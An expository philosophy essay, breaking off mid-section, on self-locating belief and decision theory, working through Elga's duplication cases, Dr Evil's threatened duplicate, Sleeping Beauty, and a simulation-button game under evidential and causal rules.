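# Must an agent care about its copies to reason as if its choice settles which copy it is?

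## What is it to be unsure which copy one is, and to care only about oneself?

Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about who one is, where one is, and what time it is. The usual theory of rational choice assumes that an agent knows these things. Philosophers have studied cases where the agent may be unsure, because someone else, or the same person at another time, has exactly the agent's current memories and experiences. The agent then has to decide how confident to be that it is one of them rather than the other. It also has to decide how to act when what is good for one may be bad for the other.

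In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Elga gives the example of a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers make a duplicate of him in a duplicate of his surroundings, and in the morning both men wake up in states that feel the same. Al knew the plan beforehand, so each man wakes up knowing that two people now remember being Al as a child, and that one of them never was a child. "Copy" here means either man, including the original.

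Elga's case involves no decision, but we can add one by putting a button in each room. If Al presses his, he pays £4. If the duplicate presses his, he receives £10. Should the man who has just woken up press?

That depends partly on what he knows about which of the two individuals he is. If he learned from a note on the wall that he was Al, pressing would cost him £4. Without the note, and with even odds of being either one, pressing is worth £3 to him on average.

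Whether he has a reason to press also depends on whom he cares about. He might want money for himself, whoever he turns out to be, or he might want it for Al, the original, and not mind what a duplicate gets. On waking he could describe either attitude as "looking after myself", but only the first gives him a reason to press.

It may also depend on whether the other man chooses as he does. The two have the same memories, the same character and the same view of a button, so it's reasonable to assume that they will both press it or both leave it alone. This matters to someone who cares about both men, or about Al in particular, but in this case it makes no difference to someone who cares only about the money he receives himself.

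In other cases the choice is evidence about which copy is making it, for instance because copies come into existence only if somebody chooses a certain way. Suppose an agent doesn't know which copy it is, its copies choose as it does, and it cares only about itself. Should it reason as if its choice settled which copy it is, or does that reasoning apply only to an agent that cares at least a little about its copies?

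### Centred worlds

Suppose Al could read a complete record of his world, including that the original is in the east room and the duplicate is in the west room. The record would be correct whichever man was reading it. The reader couldn't learn from it which room he was in, even by comparing it with what he saw, because the rooms look alike.

The waking man does not know which person he is. Philosophers represent the possibilities he is considering with centred worlds. Elga, following David Lewis, defines a centred world as a possible world with a marked individual and time, formally a triple (w, i, t). The man divides his credence (his degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) between (w, Al, this morning) and (w, the duplicate, this morning), which share the same w. This kind of uncertainty is called self-locating uncertainty, and a person can have it even when certain which possible world is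 actual.

Lewis argued that knowing who one is can go beyond knowing facts about the world. His example, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), involves two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows every proposition that is true of their world, but neither knows which god he is. If they found out, they would know more than before without having learned any new fact about the world.

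Not everyone accepts that description. In a discussion of Robert Stalnaker's views, Schwarz sets out an account on which a complete record would also contain non-qualitative truths, such as which person has the property of being this very individual. Anyone who also knew those truths would have to know who he was. Liao, in *What Are Centered Worlds?*, argues that marking the centre by space-time coordinates fails for two individuals in the same place, and that marking it by a person and a time fails for time travellers. Whichever view is right, the man in the room still has to act without being able to rule out either of two possibilities.

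Elga argues that centred worlds deserve equal credence when they belong to the same possible world and feel the same from the inside, so the waking man should be 50% confident that he is Al. Without the restriction to one possible world, a person would have to give equal credence to living an ordinary life and to being a deluded brain in a vat in some other possible world, which Elga calls absurd.

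### Whom the agent cares about

Desires can have a centre just as beliefs can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of David Hume and a madman, Heimson, who both want to be Hume. In one sense they want the same thing, but only Hume's desire is satisfied. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, makes the point with two nationalists in different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". Similarly, two copies who each think "everything to me!" have the same preference word for word, but they would fight over a chocolate bar.

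An agent with this attitude, indexical self-interest, cares only about what the one now deciding will go on to experience or receive, whoever that is. Indexicals are words like "I" and "now", whose reference depends on who is speaking and when.

Interest in a named individual is concern for one particular person, such as Al, whether or not the one deciding is Al. Ordinarily nobody has to choose between this attitude and concern for oneself, whoever one is, because the person I call "I" is also the person with my name and history. After duplication these can be different people, and Armstrong argues that "selfish" then has no single clear meaning.

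An agent may also be selfless in the sense that it cares about a cause and not about anyone's welfare, including its own. Armstrong's examples of such causes are increasing the number of paperclips, enhancing shareholder value and awaiting the Messiah. The goals of such an agent's copies don't conflict, since a paperclip counts the same whoever makes it.

Copy-altruism is concern for the welfare of all one's copies. The agent can value either the total welfare of its copies or the average. Both methods rank the options the same way when the number of copies is fixed. The choice between them matters when the number is uncertain, because a gain of £1 to each of two copies is twice as good as a gain of £1 to a single copy if the agent adds, but equally good if it averages.

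### Two decision rules

Under both of the main decision rules, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes expected utility as a weighted average of how good the possible outcomes are. The weights are the probabilities of states, which are the ways things might be that bear on the outcome. The two rules use different probabilities.

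Under evidential decision theory the weight on a state is its probability given that the agent performs the act:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Here A is the act, S runs over the states, and u(A, S) is the utility of doing A in state S. P(S | A) is the ordinary conditional probability, P(S & A) / P(A), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. In effect, the agent asks how well off it should expect to be if it learns that it has done A.

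Under causal decision theory the states, written K, are ones that the act cannot affect, and their weights stay the same whichever act the agent is considering:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

The overview *Causal decision theories* explains how to do this. The agent imagines the universe as it will already be at the moment of acting, changes only the physical act, and works out what would happen next.

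In the button case, nothing that happens in one room affects the other, so a causal theorist holds the other man's choice fixed. An evidential theorist who assumes that the two men choose alike treats one man's pressing as evidence that the other presses too. The table gives the value of pressing, compared with not pressing, for a man who is 50% confident that he is Al.

| What he cares about | Causal rule | Evidential rule, matching choices |
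|---|---|---|
| Himself, whichever man he is | +£3 | +£3 |
| Al | −£2 | −£4 |
| A cause that gets all the money | +£3 | +£6 |
| Both copies, by sum | +£3 | +£6 |
| Both copies, by average | +£1.50 | +£3 |

On the causal rule, the figure for the man who cares about Al is −£2, because there is a half chance that he is Al and loses £4, and a half chance that he is the duplicate, whose button does nothing to Al. On the evidential rule, he expects Al to press if he does, so Al loses £4 whichever man he is. If the men's choices were unrelated, the evidential figures would equal the causal ones. The two rules give the same figure only in the top row, because nothing the other man does there affects what this man receives.

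Lewis thought that decision theory could handle centred worlds with very little change, by replacing worlds with centred worlds. That seems right for a single choice with given credences, as here. The difficulties begin when the number of copies isn't known and we have to explain where the credences come from.

### Sleeping Beauty

The standard example of this is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga (2000) introduced to the philosophical literature in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all of this. When she wakes up, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

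One answer is 1/2. She was 50% confident in heads before she fell asleep, she knew that she would wake up at least once, and now she has woken up. The other answer is 1/3. If the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of all the wakings would follow heads.

Elga defends 1/3 as follows. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so she must give tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday equal credence. Suppose also that the researchers toss the coin only after the Monday waking, which they may as well do, since they wake her on Monday however it lands. If Beauty then learned that it was Monday, the fair toss would still be to come, and she should give heads 1/2. So she must give heads-and-Monday the same credence as tails-and-Monday, and each of the three possibilities gets 1/3.

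Someone who answers 1/2 gives heads-and-Monday 1/2 and each of the tails wakings 1/4. If she then learns that it is Monday and updates in the normal way, her confidence in heads rises to (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3, which is strange for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. Some defenders of 1/2 reject this update and stay at 1/2. Elga admits that 1/3 is awkward too, because Beauty's confidence in heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3 overnight although she has learned nothing new about which world she is in and could have predicted the drop on Sunday.

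The same puzzle arises with copies in place of wakings. In Armstrong's version, a machine creates one person on heads and two on tails, in separate, identical rooms. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) stresses that "halfing" and "thirding", the names for the two answers, refer to general methods, not particular fractions. In halfing, each world keeps the probability it had from the outside, which is divided among the copies in it. In thirding, each copy gets a weight equal to the outside probability of its world, and the weights are then scaled to add up to 1, so worlds with more copies become more probable. If heads produced one person and tails nine, halfing would still give 1/2 for heads, while thirding would give 1/10.

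Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that both methods divide credence evenly between the copies within a single world. The researchers duplicate Al whatever happens, so either method gives him a credence of 1/2, and we could discuss his case without settling this dispute.

Watching what Beauty buys won't reveal her credence in heads, because her choices also depend on her decision rule. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, discusses a bet from Christopher Hitchcock in which Beauty can buy a ticket at every waking. It costs 10 and pays 20 if the coin landed heads. A halfer who follows the causal rule expects to break even, since she has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 10. A halfer who follows the evidential rule reasons that on tails she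 buys the ticket twice and loses 20. She refuses because the ticket is worth (1/2 × 10) − (1/2 × 20) = −5. A thirder who follows the causal rule also refuses, because for her it is worth (1/3 × 10) − (2/3 × 10), or about −3.3. Both refuse because of the second waking on tails, which the evidential halfer includes in the stakes and the causal thirder includes in the probability.

The evidential halfer adds Monday's loss to Tuesday's, which assumes that she cares about both. In the version with created people, a copy who cared only about her own money would count a loss of 10 on tails instead of 20, and would break even again. Armstrong objects more generally that betting arguments for thirding take for granted how much each copy values the others.

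### Acting on uncertainty, and acting as if the choice settled it

It is easy to slide between two claims about an agent that doesn't know its position.

One claim is that the agent should act on its uncertainty. In Al's case this means weighing the £10 and the £4 by his credence in being each man, instead of assuming that he is Al because he remembers being Al. A follower of either decision rule can agree to this.

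The other, much stronger claim is that the agent should act as if its choice settled which copy it is, so that it expects to be one copy if it chooses one way and another if it chooses differently. Al's case doesn't support this claim. Both men exist whatever they do, and they press or refrain together, so the waking man's credence that he is the duplicate is 1/2 whether or not he presses. His choice is therefore no evidence about which room he is in, although it is excellent evidence about what the man in the other room will do.

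For the choice to carry that information, the copies have to depend on it. The researchers might, for example, make duplicates only if the original Al presses, and start each duplicate in the state Al was in just before he decided. The idea is that a man who finds himself pressing learns something about who he probably was all along, not that pressing turns Al into a duplicate. A causal theorist can accept this and still say that it gives the man no reason to press or to refrain, because his choice can't affect whether he is the original or a duplicate.

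One can also dispute whether an agent who creates many copies of people in its own situation thereby gains evidence that it is such a copy. Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, rejects the similar inference that running many simulations of worlds like ours must raise the odds that we are in a simulation ourselves.

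## Can a copy's existence move someone who cares nothing for the copy?

Elga's own example has higher stakes than Al's button. Dr Evil is on the moon, in a battlestation that nobody can break into, and plans to destroy the Earth. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never sends false or misleading messages. It says that the Force has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. Dup's experiences match Dr Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the same message. If Dup goes through the motions of deactivating the station and surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

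The Force can't reach Dr Evil, so it can only carry out this threat against Dup, and Dr Evil doesn't care about Dup. Does he have any reason to surrender?

Elga describes two ways Dr Evil might reason after reading the message. In the first, he thinks that Dr Evil and Dup are both in exactly his present state of mind, so he can't be sure which of them he is. If he is Dup and carries on, the Force will torture him. He decides that the evil plans aren't worth that risk and that he should surrender.

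Dr Evil might instead have thought the matter through before any message came. At that point, he is sure that he is Dr Evil and that his station is safe. The Force may be able to duplicate him, but he doesn't care what happens to duplicates. He might conclude that if the Force makes one, he should stay certain that he is Dr Evil, and that the duplicate should be certain of it too, though it will be wrong.

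Elga thinks that Dr Evil should surrender, but he doesn't object to Dr Evil's indifference to duplicates. The argument for surrender is as selfish as the argument against it. Elga rejects the claim that Dr Evil should stay certain of who he is after reading the message. If Dr Evil becomes unsure whether he is the duplicate, he has to worry about being tortured himself.

### Working out the decision

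Let p be the reader's credence that he is Dr Evil. Let b be what he gains by carrying on instead of surrendering if he is Dr Evil, and let t be how much worse torture is for him than good treatment if he is Dup. Setting the value of surrender at zero in both cases gives this table.

| | He is Dr Evil (credence p) | He is Dup (credence 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | +b | −t |
| Surrender | 0 | 0 |

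Carrying on is worth pb − (1 − p)t, so he should surrender if (1 − p)t is greater than pb. If he is 50% confident that he is Dr Evil, he should surrender if torture would be worse for him than his plans would be good (t > b).

This assumes indexical self-interest. Someone who cared only about Dr Evil, the named individual, would have no reason to surrender at any value of p above zero, because Dr Evil is safe on the moon and would lose his plans by surrendering. If Dr Evil is indexically self-interested, he may still be right to surrender given what he knew, even though he gives up b and gets nothing for it, much as a person who insures a house usually gets nothing for the premium.

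A follower of causal decision theory can accept all of this. The man reading the message was already Dr Evil or Dup before he picked it up, and nothing he does now will change that, so he uses the same p for both acts.

He doesn't have to assume that the two men will choose alike either. Their experiences stay the same throughout, so presumably both will surrender or neither will. But even if they chose differently at the last moment, each man would still get the results of his own act, and the figures in the table wouldn't change. The evidential rule also gives the same answer, because surrendering, like pressing Al's button, is no evidence about which man he is. The only uncertainty he acts on is the uncertainty he had before he chose, so he isn't treating his choice as settling which man he is.

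In *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, Rees points out that Dr Evil's case differs from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty may lose the same bet twice, so the odds at which she should bet can differ from her credence. Dr Evil can't be both himself and the duplicate, so there is no bet to count twice.

Rees also changes the numbers. In his version the duplicate is a brain in a vat, and Dr Evil thinks there is only a 50% chance that the brain works. Rees gives him the halfer's credence of 1/4 in being the brain, so Dr Evil should surrender if t is more than three times b. A thirder would put that credence at 1/3, so Dr Evil should surrender if t is more than twice b. If there are certainly nine working brains, his credence in being Dr Evil falls to 1/10, and he should surrender if torture is more than a ninth as bad as his plans are good.

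### Why he should doubt that he is Dr Evil

All these calculations work only if p is less than 1. But Dr Evil remembers growing up as an evil mastermind, and people are normally right to trust their memories.

Elga replies with the case of O'Leary, who is spending the night locked in the boot of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, by which time he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he doesn't remember waking before. Usually that would be good evidence that he hadn't, but he would have no such memory at 2:00 either, so he can't use its absence to tell the time. In the same way, the reader of the message can't use his memory of an evil childhood to tell whether he is Dup, because he would have that memory even if he were.

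The reader of the message should still trust his memories as a record of Dr Evil's life, and doubt only whether that life was his. Elga compares him to someone who has just received memories transplanted from another person's childhood, including one of holding a one-eyed teddy bear. That person should believe that some child held the bear, but that he himself never did.

A different account of evidence could block this argument. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, cites Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence depends on what he knows. If Dr Evil knows that he is on the moon, that knowledge is part of his evidence and rules out his being Dup. Dup can't have the same evidence, however similar things feel to him, because he isn't on the moon. On this view p could be 1 for Dr Evil, and the threat would fail. Weatherson also discusses John Campbell's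 view that two people in duplicate prison cells have different experiences because they are looking at different coffee cups. If Campbell is right, Dr Evil and Dup were never in the same state, and Elga's principle doesn't apply to them.

Weatherson doesn't think this objection is devastating, since Elga would surely reject both views. It's also not clear that Williamson's view helps Dr Evil much. Someone who learns from a reliable source that the thermometer in front of him may be a fake should stop relying on it, even if it's genuine. Dr Evil has learned from a perfectly reliable source that someone who isn't Dr Evil is having exactly his experiences. A defender of Williamson's view would have to explain why Dr Evil still knows he is on the moon after learning this.

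### The argument for exactly one half

Elga thinks the reader should be exactly 50% confident that he is Dr Evil. This follows from Elga's principle of equal credence, which he argues for by adding a coin toss to the story of Al and his duplicate.

In Toss and Duplication, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads while Al is asleep. They duplicate him however it lands. The man who wakes up doesn't know how the coin landed or whether he is Al, so there are four possibilities. Elga makes three claims about them:

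1. The man's credence in heads should be 10%, because that was the chance and he has learned nothing about the toss.
2. If he learned that he was Al, his credence in heads should still be 10%, because the duplication happens in the same way whether the coin lands heads or tails.
3. If he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads should still be 10%.

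By claim 2, heads-and-Al has a tenth of the combined credence in heads-and-Al and tails-and-Al. By claim 3, it also has a tenth of the combined credence in heads-and-Al and tails-and-duplicate. So tails-and-Al and tails-and-duplicate must have the same credence. Tails has 90% in total, so each gets 45%. Claim 2 then gives heads-and-Al 5%, which leaves 5% for heads-and-duplicate. His credence in being Al is 5% + 45%, or 50%.

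Elga expects readers to accept claims 1 and 2 and to question claim 3, which he defends with another case, Coma. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but if the coin lands heads they wake only Al and put the duplicate into a coma, and if it lands tails they do the opposite. Whoever wakes up in Coma knows just what claim 3 describes. Elga says that person's credence in heads should be 10%, because Al knew the chance of heads before he went to sleep and has neither gained nor lost any information relevant to the toss.

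Someone might object that the man remembers being Al, so he should believe that he is Al and that the coin landed heads. Elga replies that Al had trouble getting to sleep because he would probably end up in a coma. If the objection were right, whoever woke up should announce with relief that he had avoided the coma, and Al could have predicted this the night before. Nine times out of ten, the man making the announcement would be the duplicate. Elga also rejects a compromise he credits to Jim Pryor, on which the memories should raise the man's credence in heads slightly above 10%.

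### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that the defence of claim 3 is circular. They think the man who wakes up in Coma has lost and gained relevant information. He has lost the knowledge that he is Al, and he has learned that he is Al if and only if the coin landed heads. How this should affect his view of the coin depends on how likely he thought it was that he was Al.

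Suppose that his credence in being Al would be a in Toss and Duplication, where both men wake up. By Bayes' theorem, his credence in heads on waking up in Coma should be

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a))

If a is 1/2, this comes to 0.05 / 0.5, or 10%, as Elga says. If a is 0.9, it comes to 0.09 / 0.18, or 50%. The result is 10% only if a is 1/2, which is what Elga was trying to prove.

Elga replied by email that one could accept claim 3 as a premise if it seemed plausible on independent grounds. Azhar and colleagues, who summarise the exchange with his permission, agree that this would avoid the circularity, but they don't find the claim plausible unless one already accepts equal credence.

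Elga could not easily support claim 3 with a general rule that credence in a coin toss should stay the same unless one learns something new about the world. His own answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem breaks that rule, so he needs a reason specific to Coma.

Frequencies might provide one. If the researchers ran Coma a hundred times, about ninety of the hundred people who woke up would be duplicates. A man who knew this when he woke up and was still 50% confident of being the original would have to explain why he was an exception, when all the others had the same sort of memories. A critic could answer that the man already assumes a kind of indifference if he treats himself as a typical member of the group. That seems right, but if we are willing to assume it, we don't need the coin, because half of the people who wake up in Duplication are originals.

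So the best support for 1/2 may be that the man has no reason to favour either possibility. Azhar and colleagues similarly think equal credence is a reasonable default even though nobody has derived it. They also agree that Dr Evil should surrender if his fear of torture outweighs the thrill of his plans.

In *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, Marcoci (2018) objects instead that Elga's argument relies on the mistake people make in the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers her a swap. Swapping wins two times out of three, but many people see no reason to do it because they think the car is equally likely to be behind either closed door. The host had only one door he could open if her first pick was wrong, but two if it was right. She has to consider how likely he was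 to open this door in each case. Marcoci's thesis, *Formal explorations in collective and individual rationality* (2017), makes the same objection to every existing justification of the principle.

Asking the contestant's question about Coma brings us back to the formula. If the coin landed heads, the man wakes up only if he is Al, and if it landed tails, he wakes up only if he is the duplicate. So his waking up favors neither heads nor tails only if he was equally likely to be either man. 1/2 therefore remains unproved. The lack of a proof doesn't save Dr Evil from the threat, since it gives him no reason to think he is on the moon.

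### Does he need an exact credence?

Weatherson doubts that the man should have any precise credence about who he is. Weatherson distinguishes risk from uncertainty, following the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player faces risk, because she doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each number the same definite probability. A nuclear attack on an American city this century is a matter of uncertainty, because nobody has a comparable reason to give it a definite probability. Weatherson thinks that the question of which copy one is also involves uncertainty, and that Elga treats it as risk.

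He represents an uncertain opinion by a range of credences instead of a single one. The man could have the same range, from 0.2 to 0.8, for being Al and for being the duplicate. He would then treat the two possibilities alike without being 50% confident of either.

Weatherson thinks the coin in Coma becomes uncertain too, and compares it to a bet on a horse race. Mack rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. When she hears that Mack has won, she learns that the die landed on the winning horse's number. Her credence that he rolled a 2 was 1/6, but now it has to be as vague as her opinion about whether horse 2 won. If the man in Coma has a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for being Al, the formula gives him a range of about 3% to 31% for heads. Elga says the man has no reason to move away from 10% in either direction, but Weatherson answers that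 this doesn't give him a reason to stay at 10%.

Weatherson also finds problems with the principle itself. Elga's version compares possibilities that are specific in every detail. Suppose Dr Evil hears of a new element and has no idea of its exact half-life. The half-life could have infinitely many values, so he gives credence zero to every fully detailed possibility. He then satisfies the principle even if he is certain he is on the moon. Weatherson suggests a stronger wording that rules this out.

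Infinitely many duplicates cause more trouble. In one of Weatherson's examples, Dr Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of a woman called Morgan and numbers them. If she should give each number the same credence of being hers, that credence has to be zero, although she is certain to have some number. This breaks countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of a countable list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their probabilities. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought we should give up that rule anyway, and Weatherson doesn't claim that his argument is conclusive.

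Another example needs only the possibility of infinitely many copies. Dr Evil tells Odysseus that he will roll a die and torture him if it lands 6. Otherwise he will make two duplicates, tell them the same story and roll again, either torturing both or making two duplicates of each, and so on. The man hearing the story knows that the next roll has a 1 in 6 chance of landing 6. But if there is one Odysseus in the end, Dr Evil tortures him, if there are three he tortures two, and if there are seven he tortures four. Whatever the total, he tortures more than half of them, so by the principle of equal credence the man should put his chance of torture above 1/2. These examples count against equal credence as a general rule, but they don't give the reader of a message about a single duplicate any reason to be sure which man he is.

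### How much doubt is enough?

If torture is bad enough, Dr Evil can be fairly confident that he is Dr Evil and still have reason to surrender. His credence in being Dup only has to exceed b / (b + t).

| How bad torture is compared with what he gains by carrying on | Surrender if credence in being Dup is above |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 3 times as bad | 25% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |

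The same test works with Weatherson's ranges. If the reader's credence in being Dr Evil runs from 0.2 to 0.8, surrender is better throughout the range once torture is more than four times as bad as his plans are good. If the range runs from 0 to 1, some credences favour surrender and others favour carrying on. Weatherson thinks that this kind of ignorance gives little or no guidance. Even so, a cautious person who compared the worst outcome of each option would surrender.

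The objections of Azhar and colleagues, Marcoci and Weatherson to the derivation therefore matter less to the decision than one might expect, because they concern the exact figure. However, Azhar and colleagues show that Al could start with any credence in being Al without contradicting himself. A Dr Evil who was 99.9% confident that he was on the moon would be consistent too, and he would carry on unless torture was more than 999 times as bad as his plans were good. The point about memory counts against such confidence, because he would have the same memories if he were Dup. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, would allow Dr Evil still more freedom, because she thinks that such credences only encode a person's practical goals.

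### The brain race

In a story by Hartry Field, a maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that a program is giving each of them the experience of a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. Elga thinks the man is right to wonder whether he is one of these brains, and should be confident that he is if there are very many of them. Schwarz rejects the principle because it could similarly require him to be very uncertain whether he has hands.

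Elga himself is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth should depend on a race to make more brains. Dr Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as him and each set to be tortured if it surrendered. On reading the message, he should then be confident that he is one of those brains, and so should not surrender. The Force could respond by making thousands of brains that will suffer if they don't surrender, and Dr Evil could then make millions of his own.

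The principle implies a closer race than that. Suppose that the Force has m duplicates who will be tortured if they carry on, and Dr Evil has n brains who will be tortured equally badly if they surrender. The reader of the message gives equal credence to being Dr Evil, each duplicate and each brain. He should therefore surrender only if (m − n)t is greater than b, where t is how bad the torture is and b is how good the plans are. A single brain in the battlestation would cancel out Dup. If t is greater than b, the Force can win by having one more duplicate than Dr Evil has brains, and nobody has to care about any of the duplicates or brains.

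## Can a choice be evidence about which copy is choosing?

Dr Evil's decision is no evidence about who he is, because the Force made Dup before he decided. The 2014 forum post *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, by a user called pallas, describes a game in which the copies exist only if the original makes a certain choice.

A woman, X, stands in front of a computer with two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If she presses "sim", the computer simulates a thousand exact copies of her, each facing what looks like the same computer and buttons. A copy's buttons don't create more copies, but the copy can't tell. Each one's payoff depends on whether she is X or a copy and on which button she presses.

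| | Presses "sim" | Presses "not sim" |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 1 | 0.9 |
| Each copy | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Every player knows these rules. They are all egoists, so none of them gains anything from what another player receives. Since they are identical and seem to face the same situation, they will all press the same button. A player looking at the screen doesn't know whether she is X or a copy. Which button should she press?

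The post first gave the payoffs as utilities, but pallas restated the game in money because identical agents with separate utility functions can look like a contradiction. The original gets $10 for "sim" and $9 for "not sim", and a copy gets $2 for "sim" and $1 for "not sim". Each player wants to maximise her own expected money after the game, which is indexical self-interest.

The puzzle appears when a player asks what she should expect to receive after pressing each button. Some readers saw no puzzle, since "sim" pays her 0.1 more whoever she is.

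### What each button is worth

If she presses "not sim", the original pressed it too, because all players choose alike. There are then no copies, so she must be the original, and she gets 0.9.

Suppose she presses "sim". The original did the same, so there are 1,001 players, and she can't tell which one she is. If she gives each possibility equal credence, she has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the original.

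V(sim) = (1/1,001 × 1) + (1,000/1,001 × 0.2) = 201/1,001, or about 0.20

V(not sim) = 0.9

In the dollar version, a follower of evidential decision theory expects about $2.01 from "sim" and $9 from "not sim", so she presses "not sim" even if she doesn't care about any of the copies.

The game also works if "sim" creates one copy instead of a thousand. "Sim" is then worth (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, which is still less than 0.9. With ten copies it is worth about 0.27, and with more its value falls towards 0.2.

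The argument doesn't need exactly equal credence either. Adlam argues that people aren't rationally required to divide their credence equally between being a real person and being a simulation with the same experiences, because no physical process assigns a person to one or the other. On her view, a person can reasonably be confident that she isn't simulated. If c is the player's credence in being a copy, given that she presses "sim", then "sim" is worth 1 − 0.8c, which is less than 0.9 when c is above 1/8. So Adlam's view allows a player to press "sim", but only if she is at least 7/8 confident of being the original while believing that a thousand copies share her experience.

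One commenter thought the calculation was circular, because the button the agent presses depends on what she expects to get, which depends on how likely she is to be a copy, which depends on the button she presses. Another replied that the agent can suppose she presses each button in turn, work out her credences and expected payoff in each case, and compare the two payoffs.

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) had already studied a case where this matters. An absent-minded driver has to take the second exit from a highway to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he takes neither, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

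If he has decided to exit, he can conclude he is at the first exit, since he would never reach the second. If he has decided to continue, he gives each exit a probability of 1/2. If he keeps that 1/2 while he considers exiting, exiting seems to be worth 2, twice as much as the motel, although a driver who exits whenever he can always ends up in the disastrous area. If he pairs each act with the credences that go with it, exiting is worth 0 and continuing is worth 1. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) likewise defines a player's credence about her position as always conditional on the strategy she uses.

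### Evidence about who she already was

Replying to a comment, pallas wrote that the act "determines the probability of which agent you have been all along", and that it therefore "influences" whether the player is X or a copy. He added that many people dislike this use of "influences".

A choice can indicate something without causing it. Bostrom, in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, compares such choices to a falling barometer, which is a good sign of rain but doesn't cause it. In his main example, Adam and Eve know they are the first two people, and that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Adam is lazy and would rather not hunt, so he firmly resolves to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past the cave. Ordinarily the chance of that is 1 in 10,000.

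Adam then reasons as if he were a random pick from all the people who will ever live. If there will be billions of people, his chance of being one of the first two is roughly one in a billion, and if there will only ever be two, he is certain to be one of them. So he should think a deer about 100,000 times as likely as no deer. Bostrom accepts that Adam should expect the deer on this principle, but denies that Adam has any power over deer. He argues that the probability of a deer, given that Adam forms the intention, can be high even if it is false that a deer would have come if Adam had formed it.

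The two also differ in the simulation game. Suppose X presses "not sim" and gets 0.9. She was the original, so she would have got 1 if she had pressed "sim". But before she chose, she was right to think that a player who presses "sim" should expect about 0.20, because nearly every player who presses it is a copy.

The player's evidence is much less contentious than Adam's. Adam knows who he is, and he gets his prediction only by treating himself as a random draw from all of humanity. Bostrom finds the results of this reasoning so counterintuitive that he moves to a more general theory. The player doesn't know who she is, and if all players choose alike, it follows by logic alone that anyone who presses "not sim" is the original.

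### Concern for the copies

The same evidential reasoning gives different answers for players who care about other things.

| What the player cares about | "Sim" | "Not sim" | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herself, whichever player she is | about 0.20 | 0.9 | "Not sim" |
| The original | 1 | 0.9 | "Sim" |
| All the players, by sum | 201 | 0.9 | "Sim" |
| All the players, by average | about 0.20 | 0.9 | "Not sim" |

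A player who cares only about the original doesn't mind that she is probably a copy. If she presses "sim", so does the original, who gets 1 instead of 0.9.

A player who adds up everyone's payoffs gets 1 + (1,000 × 0.2) = 201 from "sim". One commenter on the post proposed this as a simpler version of the game, in which all the players share a single utility function, but it removes the conflict. A player who wanted the money for a cause would also add up everyone's payoffs and press "sim".

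A self-interested player who gives equal credence to being each of 1,001 people expects the average of what they receive, so self-interest and concern for the average give the same figure. The two attitudes still differ, because if she were 95% confident of being the original even given "sim", her own expected payoff would be 0.96, while the average would stay at 0.20.

So a player doesn't need to care about her copies to arrive at "not sim", and if she cares about their total welfare, she should press the other button.

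Very little concern of that kind is enough to justify pressing "sim". Suppose a player values each other player's payoff at a fraction w of her own. If she presses "sim", she expects about 0.20 for herself, and the others expect a total of about 200.8. She should press "sim" if 0.20 + 200.8w is greater than 0.9, which means w must be above about 0.0035. In the dollar version, she only has to value another player's dollar at slightly more than a third of a cent of her own. If "sim" creates a single copy, she has to value the other player's payoff at more than half of her own. A game with a thousand copies is therefore a strong argument for "not sim" only if the player is a complete egoist.

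### Why halfing and thirding agree here

Beauty's credence in heads depended on whether she was a halfer or a thirder. The simulation game also leaves the number of copies open before the player chooses, but the halfer and thirder methods give the player the same figures.

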